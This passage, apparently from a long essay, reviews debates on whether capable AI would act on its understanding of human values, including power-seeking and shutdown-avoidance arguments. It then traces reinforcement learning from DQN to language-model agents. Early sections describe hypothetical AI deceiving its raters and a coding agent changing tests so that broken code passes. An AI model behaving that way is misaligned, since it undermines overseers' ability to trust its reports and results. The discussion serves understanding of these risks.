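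Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard to produce an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgment in plain English. Engineers might soon be able to use such judgments as the standard for another machine. Barnett agreed that making a machine care about the standard was a separate problem.

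Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made it harder. Another commenter pointed out that a programmer could also refer to human values in a few words, by telling a machine to phone a stranger and ask what is good, but that this would not make the machine safe. Someone else answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine that makes the decision.

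Barnett was right that something important had changed. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues had already admitted that neither of them expected machines to become so good at language before they could match people at science. If machines gain understanding early, engineers can refer to that understanding when they set the goal, and Bensinger's argument about timing is much weaker.

Even if a machine understands early, training may not make it act on what it understands. A defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. A machine's experiments will fail if its theory of chemistry is wrong, but it can do good chemistry while being indifferent to human welfare. A critic answered that trainers can bite back too, and that if half of a model's training examples penalize bad conduct, training will penalize bad preferences as much as false beliefs.

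The critic's answer holds as long as the trainers can recognize bad behavior. In the online discussion of the philosopher Leonard Dung's 2024 paper, *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a defender of the paper conceded that GPT-4 usually follows instructions as intended. But a more powerful system might win the same approval by deceiving the people who rate it. Approval would then be the crude target, much as in the tiny speakers example from Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard.

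### How far a machine would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. He would find money useful too, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to want power so much more than anything else that it would accept the permanent loss of human control to get it. Thorstad concludes that the usual arguments don't show a machine would want power this much.

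One of those arguments is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favor keeping options open. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. Shutdown comes first in two of them, and an outcome of staying on comes first in the other four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, shutdown would come first in only one out of a hundred rankings.

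Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with eight harmless states that the robot can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. Eight of the ten possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the best outcome is there in 80% of possible rankings. By the same reasoning, most robots would choose to count sheep forever, and designers could remove the danger by letting them. If a sophisticated robot would instead see all eight states as much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is a poor predictor of what it will do, and the original argument fails too.

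Counting possible values also doesn't show which ones training is likely to produce. Thorstad can think of many crimes to commit against an old lady crossing the street, and only one way of helping her across. Adding blackmail and murder to the list doesn't make him more likely to have grown up wanting to harm her. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's simpler claim that a machine already pursuing a bad goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

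Thorstad also tested an example from Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider giving people tumors. Its reply rejected the idea and stated that the aim would be to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad concludes that people cannot simply assume that an advanced machine will understand its instructions crudely. He grants that trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, but notes that the known examples involve errors far smaller than a catastrophe would require.

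GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a capable machine would understand the request. It is much weaker evidence that the machine would not follow the crude target anyway, because Yudkowsky would expect a machine that did so to give the same answer. Thorstad asked the model what it would do but did not test what it does when it can act.

### An observation that could decide it

Hibbard and Loosemore expected a capable machine's understanding of people to guide its actions. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought a machine could understand what people wanted without acting on it. To distinguish these views, researchers could look for a system that describes an action as not what people wanted but takes it anyway.

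If a system took a forbidden shortcut, researchers would need to rule out innocent explanations. The system might have misunderstood the situation until someone pointed out the mistake, it might be playing a part that a user had asked for, or it might have no way to decline. A careful experiment would therefore ask for the system's judgment before it acts, give it an honest way to finish or give up, and let the forbidden shortcut earn a higher score. If capable systems consistently passed up the shortcut, even with no sign that anyone was watching, that would be good support for Hibbard and Loosemore's view.

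The experiment could count against the skeptics even if the system threatened nobody. For example, a programming agent could write in its notes that the user wants working code, then change the tests so that broken code passes.

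## How reinforcement learning joined perception to action, 2013 to 2019

A programming agent that rewrites its own tests already meets one of the four requirements for the feared machine, because its score shapes what it does. In 2013, it was hard to get a machine to learn much from a score. Engineers usually had to build a model of the task first or reduce the sensor readings to a few hand-picked quantities. Over the next six years, researchers found that they could skip far more of this work than most people expected.

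*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) recounts the history behind the low expectations. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level by playing against itself, but the same method did worse at chess, Go and checkers. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a learner into a wide variety of positions. Others showed that combining a standard learning rule with a neural network could make its estimates diverge instead of settling, and most of the field went back to simpler formulas.

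### Deep Q-learning

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN, that played Atari games from the screen image. Its input was the last four frames it had sampled, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. It needed several frames because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each joystick action, it output a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

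The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. At first the Q-values are meaningless, so it starts by moving at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves falls from 100% to 10%.

Suppose the program takes action $a$ on screen $s$, receives reward $r$, and sees a new screen $s'$. In its simplest form, Q-learning then corrects the old estimate like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

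Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is still partly a guess, but it is better informed than the old one because it includes a reward the agent actually received.

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. The best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, which is 1.97 above the old estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate is about 2.2.

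On the screen just before that one, the program also moved left, but no brick broke. If the old estimate for that move was 1.5, and the highest value on the next screen is now 2.2, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 2.2, or about 2.18. The estimate rises to about 1.57. The earlier move has gained some credit for a brick that broke later, although nobody labeled it as a good move. Over many updates, credit spreads to moves made earlier in the game.

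Value estimates largely answer the objection that learning from delayed rewards requires blind guessing, because they give the learner a signal at every step. But the program can't pass credit back to earlier steps until it has found some reward by chance. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and get past a skull before scoring anything, and DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN scored zero.

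Training adjusts a network's weights to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target, which also shifts its estimates for similar screens. DQN needed this because it trained on only ten million frames, far too few to learn a separate number for every possible input. Each input was four frames containing 28,224 pixels in total, so with ten levels per pixel, as in the roboticists' arithmetic, there would be $10^{28{,}224}$ states to visit.

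Sharing weights between screens also makes the learning unstable, and DeepMind used two remedies. The first was experience replay, in which the program kept its most recent million experiences in memory and trained on random batches of 32 instead of on each moment as it happened. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and a program that currently tends to move left sees mostly the left side of the game, so learning only from the latest moments can lock in a bad habit. Replay also lets the program learn from each experience many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of the 2015 version, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched replay off.

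The other remedy was the target network, a frozen copy of the network that computes the targets and is updated to match the live network only at intervals. Without it, the two nearly identical screens in the Breakout example would cause a problem, because raising the estimate for the first would probably raise the estimate for the second as well. If the second estimate rose by 0.2, the target would rise by about 0.2 too, so the network's own corrections would keep raising the number it was being trained to match. The 2013 paper already held the older weights fixed in its formula for the target, and the 2015 version made the frozen copy a separate part of the program.

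### What the Atari results showed

Mnih and colleagues trained the same network design on seven games, from scratch for each one. Ten million frames is about 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The human scores in the table come from an expert who had played each game for around two hours. The last column uses the scale that Google Research applied to the later version, on which random play counts as 0% and the human as 100%.

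| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

In 2015, DeepMind published results in *Nature* for its program DQN on 49 Atari games. DQN matched or beat a professional games tester at many of them, but it did worst at games that need a long-term strategy. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across a standard set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

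DQN learned to play Atari games without being told what a ball or a brick was and without a model of any game. Its success contradicted the belief that TD-Gammon had been a fluke and showed that a neural network could learn from reward without diverging. It also weakened the case for hand-picked features, since DQN beat earlier learning programs that relied on them.

The researchers still gave DQN a lot of help. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, could run the game for as long as they wanted. It also reported every change in the score without error, so they didn't have to build a detector. They counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same settings for every game but meant that DQN couldn't tell a large bonus from a small one. They showed DQN only every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where they switched to every third after noticing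 that the blinking lasers were invisible.

The Atari results did not address Dmytry's objection, because he had always accepted that software can raise a number inside a computer. They did little to address the roboticists' objections either, because an emulator does not wear out as a robot does.

### Robot arms that learned from camera images

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) at the University of California, Berkeley, took on the problem with a physical robot, a PR2. Their network converted camera images and joint readings directly into the turning force for each of the seven joints in the robot's arm. The robot learned to fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, screw a cap onto a bottle, get the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and hang a coat hanger on a rack.

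The input had about 200,000 dimensions, so learning from scratch by trial and error would have taken far too long. The researchers instead used guided policy search, which splits the job into two stages. First, the robot learned a simple controller for each of several starting positions, nine in the case of the cube. These controllers received the cube's exact position instead of using the camera. The network then learned by supervised learning to produce the same motor commands from the images. The two stages alternated, and the controllers gradually shifted toward the situations that the network's own behavior led to. After training, the network could handle cube positions it had never seen, without being given the cube's location.

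The robot needed only tens of minutes of practice. A later review, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), put the total time for such tasks at two to three hours, including resets and computing.

Resetting objects between attempts had been one of the worst burdens in robotics, but the Berkeley group had the robot reset the cube itself. The robot held the cube in its left hand, so it could move the cube to a new position after each attempt and always track its location. This method would not work for a spilled drink. The researchers also wrote the cost function, a formula that penalized the distance between the object and its target, and trained the network's visual layers beforehand to locate objects.

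The result contradicted only part of the 2013 case against learning robots. A single network could replace the separate hand-built stages for vision and joint control, and training vision and control together worked better than training them apart. But the roboticists had credited earlier successes to approximate models and prior knowledge, and guided policy search relied on both. Methods without a model took longer. Ibarz and colleagues compare two experiments in stacking Lego blocks. One took about ten minutes with a model, and the other took more than two hours without one.

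At Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) relied on extensive practice instead of clever design. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick things up over two months. One arm making an attempt every 30 seconds would have needed about nine months of continuous work. A network learned to predict from camera images whether a gripper movement would end in a successful grasp, and the robots used those predictions to steer their grippers. This method was closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning, but the robots generated their own training examples. They could then pick up objects they had not encountered before.

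Most learned skills were narrower than that. According to Ibarz and colleagues, robots that learned individual tasks from images could generally handle only the objects they had trained on, and realistic changes in how the scene looked easily disrupted them. Reward was also a problem, because a robot that sees only through a camera has to judge its success through the camera too. Engineers might have to hand-build a vision system for that, which partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

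### Go and chess

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with around 250 legal choices at each one, so there are roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed them down. One network learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict the expert's next move, and got it right 57% of the time. A copy of that network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward for moves before the end. It then beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

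Another network learned to predict the winner from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone. So they trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through the most promising moves and used this network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

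AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, which people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

Imitating people was responsible for part of this. The network that did so was better at suggesting moves for the search than the one trained by reinforcement learning, presumably because human players consider a wider variety of moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) described a program, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only from playing itself. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that after three days of training, the program had found strategies that human players had never discovered. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

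*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game with nearly identical settings. The chess network played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program full of hand-written chess knowledge, and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which ones were worth examining.

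Karnofsky had observed in 2012 that most superhuman programs came from people working out the right algorithm. AlphaZero was a clear exception, since its designers supplied a general learning method and the program used it to learn chess. But Karnofsky had also argued that a general intelligence trained by trial and error would need a perfect simulation of its world to practice in. AlphaZero had one because the rules of a board game simulate it perfectly, whereas nobody can write down equivalent rules for a kitchen. Its designers gave it the complete rules, which it used to work out the result of each move it considered, determine when a game was over and score it. They also designed its inputs and outputs to fit the board.

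### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players can see only the part of the map near their own units and buildings, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. For each decision, it took in about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose from at least 8,000 actions.

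On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the result mainly to scale. They used an existing learning algorithm but trained the system for ten months, with as much computation as a machine doing a million billion operations a second would do in just over two years. Every second, the system learned from about a million frames, equivalent to more than nine hours of play at normal speed. It played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

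OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although players abandoned more than 3,000 of those before the end. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

A single number, the reward, had shaped a long and complicated course of action. Loosemore had thought intelligence could not be built this way, but could reply that people had shortened the delay between actions and rewards. The real aim was to win, but the reward also included points for events such as deaths and collecting resources. The team chose these events using their knowledge of the game, and Berner and colleagues found them important for successful training.

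OpenAI's engineers also gave OpenAI Five data from the game itself instead of pixels, partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which its characters bought items. It could play only 17 of the 117 characters, and the engineers banned a few items that would have let it control several units at once.

The game's owner also kept changing the rules, once eight days before the match with OG. OpenAI Five could cope with clever opponents, but it needed engineers to adapt it when the game changed. Retraining from scratch would have cost too much, so the engineers developed a method they called surgery, which transferred the old network's skills to a new one that fitted the changed game or code. They performed it more than 20 times in ten months.

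### The case against deep reinforcement learning in 2018

Alex Irpan worked on robot learning at Google and believed in the field, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) he wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't. He thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

DQN still needed far more practice than most people, who pick up an Atari game in a few minutes. A much improved version needed 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 Atari games reached the human level. The 2015 version's median never reached that level, even after 200 million frames.

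Training was also fragile. One of the simplest tests for a learning program is to balance a simulated pendulum, a task with three numbers as input and one as output. Irpan ran the same correct program ten times, changing only the random numbers it started from, and it failed three times. He wrote that this counted as working by the standards of the field. When correct code fails this often, a researcher can't easily tell a bug from bad luck and has to test every idea with many runs.

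That made simulators even more valuable. Suppose a researcher wants to try 20 settings with five runs each, and each run takes a million steps. A single robot taking ten steps a second would need almost four months of nonstop operation to finish all hundred runs. A hundred simulated copies running in parallel at the same speed would finish in 28 hours.

Older methods often did better than deep reinforcement learning. An ordinary search program that could try out moves in the Atari emulator easily outscored DQN, although Irpan admitted that the comparison was unfair because DQN could not look ahead. Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots, mostly used classical control methods. When Irpan looked for commercial uses of deep reinforcement learning, the best examples he found were two Google projects, one to save power in data centers and one to design neural networks.

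He also described rewards that produced the wrong behavior. In one simulated task, the reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face, and the robot learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. More often, the learner got stuck in a poor strategy. One simulated runner pushed itself along on its back, probably because it had learned to flip over before it learned to run.

Irpan listed conditions that make success more likely: unlimited experience that is easy to generate, a simplified version of the problem, an opponent that improves along with the learner, and a reward that is hard to game. Go and chess meet nearly all of these conditions, while cleaning a house meets none unless someone simplifies the job as drastically as iRobot did.

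### Outside the simulator

The next year, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine obstacles to practical use. Several had also been on the roboticists' list of 2013, including too many dimensions, motors that respond late and too few trials. But the paper also covered data centers, advertising and recommendation apps. Software avoids the cost of broken gears, but a system that learns from people has to wait for their responses. After a service recommends a book, it may take weeks to find out whether the reader liked it, and unlike a simulation, this process can't be run a thousand times faster.

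A program that controls a system already in service also can't make mistakes freely while it learns. An Atari program can lose thousands of games without harm, but a program that cools a data center has to keep the machines cool during training. The data center's owners may have only records of how the previous controller behaved, and a well-run plant's records contain very few of the emergencies that are most important for the program to learn from.

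Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also found that system owners often do not know exactly what they want. They train a system to improve one measure, then discover others that they need to protect. For instance, a controller that reaches the right temperature quickly may waste energy. Data centers do not come with a score as Atari games do, so much of the work of deploying reinforcement learning goes into writing the reward.

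Skeptics had less reason to doubt that skills learned in simulation could transfer to real robots. In 2013, such skills seldom worked on a real robot if the task needed constant correction. Researchers later began routinely varying the simulator's friction, weights and other properties from run to run, so that a policy could not depend on any one set of errors. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite, among other examples, a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation in 2018. The physical hand could turn a block in its fingers, which requires constant adjustment. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought that many systems were too complicated to simulate properly, such as a cooling plant or a robot handling soft objects, or too varied for anyone to model each case.

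Chen Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* replied to Irpan two years later, arguing that new methods had tackled most of his complaints. These methods could learn from fewer trials, from previously recorded data, and from people's preferences when nobody could specify a reward. This was a fair list of research results, but in 2020 Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues still judged that much of the field's progress was hard to use in real systems, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*.

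By the end of 2019, machines could learn to act from raw images and a score, without a hand-written description of the goal, but only in closed worlds. Someone had listed the possible actions and either written the rules or arranged the objects on the table. Dota 2 has an astronomical number of possible situations, but OpenAI Five could encounter only objects that the game's programmers had put there. A robot in a stranger's kitchen would almost immediately encounter an object that its programmers had not planned for, and it would need some knowledge of kitchens before it started. Irpan had suggested giving learners such knowledge in advance and using reinforcement learning only for the final tuning, much as the first AlphaGo had learned from human games before improving through reinforcement learning. He expected general knowledge of real-world tasks to be very hard to build in, but probably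 not impossible.

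## How language models, tools and further training produced working agents

In his 2018 advice, Irpan did not say where a learner would get general knowledge of the world before it began to practice. The roboticists of 2013 had faced the same problem and supplied the knowledge by hand, one task at a time. Ordinary writing turned out to provide it. People had already described in great detail what happens in kitchens, offices and computer code, and a program that learned to predict their words picked up much of what they knew.

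### What predicting text supplies

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of one. The first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts the network to reduce its loss on existing text:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. Suppose a story reads "She filled the kettle and put it on the", and the next word is "stove". A network that gives "stove" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that word, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.5.

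This is supervised learning, but nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answers. It also avoids the practical problems of training robots, since no gears wear out and nobody has to reset the objects between attempts.

To predict text well across billions of pages, the network has to learn regularities in what the text describes, for example that stoves are hot or that a program can't add a number to a list of names. A language model can explain why cats and dogs are more alike than either is like a salamander. In 2014, Brooks thought this was beyond deep learning. An agent can often use such statements to decide what to do next, even if, as Brooks could still argue, the model doesn't know what a cat is.

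Pretraining also let people state goals in words. By 2020, GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a description or a few examples, without any change to its weights. Dmytry had asked how a programmer could ever write code that picks out real paperclips. An English instruction doesn't answer that question, because it doesn't define a paperclip. It relies on the model having learned how people use the word, just as people on LessWrong had relied on one another to understand their informal utility functions.

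A freshly pretrained model just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI further trained versions of GPT-3 on answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's answers. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion adjustable weights to the original with 175 billion.

The main benefit for reinforcement learning was a better starting point. In the earlier task of 20 yes-or-no choices, a blind guesser gets every choice right about once in a million attempts. A learner whose background knowledge gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, so it has successes to learn from almost at once. Loosemore's exponential growth still applies, because with 200 choices the same learner would succeed less than once in a billion attempts. But if training raises its accuracy per choice to 99%, it gets all 200 right in 13% of attempts.

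### The agent's loop

A language model can only produce text. An ordinary program around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
text = instruction + descriptions of the tools
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    if output contains a tool call:
        result = run(the tool call)
        text = text + output + result
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
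```

A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its input, such as a search engine and the words to search for. Suppose the owner of an online shop writes that a customer with a $50 order had to pay for shipping, although orders of $50 or more should ship free. A programming agent's run might go like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shipping rule must be in the code somewhere | Search all files for "shipping" | The cart file gives free shipping if the total is more than 50 |
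| 2 | "More than 50" leaves out exactly 50 | Change the rule to "50 or more" | File saved |
| 3 | The change may have broken something | Run the shop's tests | 41 pass; one fails because the checkout page still shows a $6 charge |
| 4 | The page may have its own copy of the rule | Search the page's code for "50" | The old rule appears there too |
| 5 | The two copies should agree | Change the second copy | File saved |
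| 6 | Check again | Run the tests | All 42 pass |

The model then writes a short explanation without a tool call, and the loop ends.

The failed test revealed a second copy of the rule, which the owner's message hadn't mentioned. The scaffold added the test result to the text, so it affected the model's next prediction. If "intent" means trying another way when the first one fails, the agent shows some intent in steps 3 to 5.

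OpenAI Five chose from a list of actions its engineers had written. The shop agent also has a short list of tools, but one of them runs any command a person could type. Nobody listed those commands in advance, or the states they can lead to, so a company's computers meet the definition of an open environment.

The line that calls `run` is the "carry out" step that would have turned Karnofsky's 2011 tool into an agent. Although training produced the model, this step is still ordinary code, separate from the model, and a cautious developer can make it wait for approval.

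### First versions, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and collect quotations in a text-only browser. It learned by imitating people who used the same browser, and then from people's comparisons of its answers. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those of the people it had imitated. It could look up information it hadn't memorized, but it used the browser only to answer questions.

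SayCan, which Google introduced in April 2022, connected a language model's general knowledge to a one-armed, wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Brooks had written that no one was really trying to make this kind of connection. The language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for a request, and a separately trained network estimated whether the skill would work from where the robot was. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. If someone had spilled a drink, for example, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "go to the counter" 0.3. If the sponge was out of reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products would be 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot would go to the counter first. Over 101 requests, it planned a correct sequence 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. The language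 model supplied common sense about which skill to use, but the skills still came from a fixed list that the robot had learned separately, often at great expense.

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, which had the model write out its reasoning between actions, as in the table above. They tested it on a text game about household chores, such as finding a lamp and examining a bowl under it. Given only one or two worked examples, the model achieved a success rate 34 percentage points higher than that of an earlier system trained by imitation.

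WebGPT and ReAct depended on people showing the model how to use its tools. Toolformer, published by researchers at Meta in February 2023, let the model learn for itself when a tool would help. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, such as a call to a calculator just before a sum, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. After training on these calls, it was often competitive with GPT-3, which was about 26 times its size.

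All these systems needed tools that somebody had adapted for them. Anthropic's computer use, released in October 2024, removed most of that work by having the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at screenshots, move the pointer and type. This made any program with a graphical interface a possible tool. At first the model completed only 14.9% of OSWorld, a set of tasks in everyday desktop software, while people complete about 72%.

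### Training on tasks that a program can check

Until then, most agents had learned from text that people wrote or from people's judgments of the results. Neither taught them how to recover from their own mistakes in the middle of a long task. Reinforcement learning could teach this if there was a way to score the outcome. Scoring is easy to automate for some tasks, since a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or run tests on code.

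DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a simple way to learn from such scores in 2024, called group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, the program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

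where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times and only the second attempt passes the tests, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The second attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. Training then raises the probability of every token in the second attempt and lowers the probability of the tokens in the rest.

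If three of the four had passed, each success would have an advantage of 0.58 and the failure would have −1.73, so the rarer outcome always gets more weight. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The starting point therefore matters a great deal, because a network starting from random weights would fail every time and the method would have no successes to compare with the failures.

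A limit stops any one batch of attempts from changing the model too much. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" means that $\rho$ counts as no lower than $1-\varepsilon$ and no higher than $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in the successful attempt had a probability of 30%, raising it to 36% improves the total, but raising it further brings no extra credit. DeepSeek also subtracted a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

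The method assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including those in any blunder the model later corrected. Unlike deep Q-learning, it mostly doesn't estimate the value of each move. Over many thousands of problems, though, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and blunders less often.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had further trained a pretrained model with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, without showing it any human solutions. The model's single-try success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model, called R1-Zero, also began to write much longer reasoning and to recheck doubtful steps, although nobody had written a rule telling it to. DeepSeek added human-readable examples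 when training the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages.

An attempt can also be an entire agent run, with all its searches, commands and results. The score comes at the end, and training changes only the probabilities of what the model wrote, since the search engine or the computer produced the rest. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, browses for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, and for others another model graded the report against a rubric, a list of points that a good report should cover. According to OpenAI, the agent learned through this training to plan a search and to backtrack when necessary.

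Runs of this kind are slow compared with simulated board games. If each takes 20 minutes and the model makes eight attempts per task, a single comparison requires 160 minutes of browsing. But unlike trials in a robot laboratory, the eight attempts can run at the same time, alongside thousands of others, and each starts from a clean copy of the same computer.

In 2026, developers worked on making long runs more efficient. Runs in the same batch can differ greatly in length, and if training waits for the slowest, most of the machines sit idle. For its GLM-5 model, released in February, the Chinese company Z.ai used some machines to keep producing runs and others to train the model on the finished ones. The drawback is that some runs come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

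Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January, to divide a job among as many as 100 helper agents. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and kept the helpers fixed, so that it could credit good results to the way the coordinator split up the work. At first the coordinator tended to do everything in sequence, so Moonshot gave it a small bonus for running helpers in parallel, then gradually removed the bonus. Roboticists used the same technique, reward shaping, for table tennis, and Moonshot applied it to office work. Moonshot reported that dividing the work made some jobs up to 4.5 times faster.

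These methods work best when results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

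### What people still build around the model

OpenAI described Deep Research's training as "end-to-end", which was true in the sense that a single reward at the end of a run shaped everything the model wrote, from the first search to the final report. The Berkeley roboticists used the term to mean that one network turns camera images into motor commands, and in that sense it is only partly true of language-model agents.

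Through training, the model gains knowledge and learns to choose the next step, check its work and judge when to stop. People write the loop, choose the tools and describe them to the model. They also decide what happens when the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, such as having the model summarize its earlier steps. And they set the permissions, such as whether the shop agent can change the live website or only a copy.

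These choices affect how capable the agent appears. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks. It uses them to pick a suitable scaffold, such as ReAct or one of the AI companies' own coding products, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the real test, which measures the model and its scaffold together.

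The hand-built part is small and general compared with that of the older robots. Kober and Peters had to supply far more for a single game of ball-in-a-cup. The loop above would work unchanged for fixing a shop, planning a vacation or searching court records. It would need the right tools and permissions for each task, but nobody would have to write down how to plan a vacation.

### The time horizon

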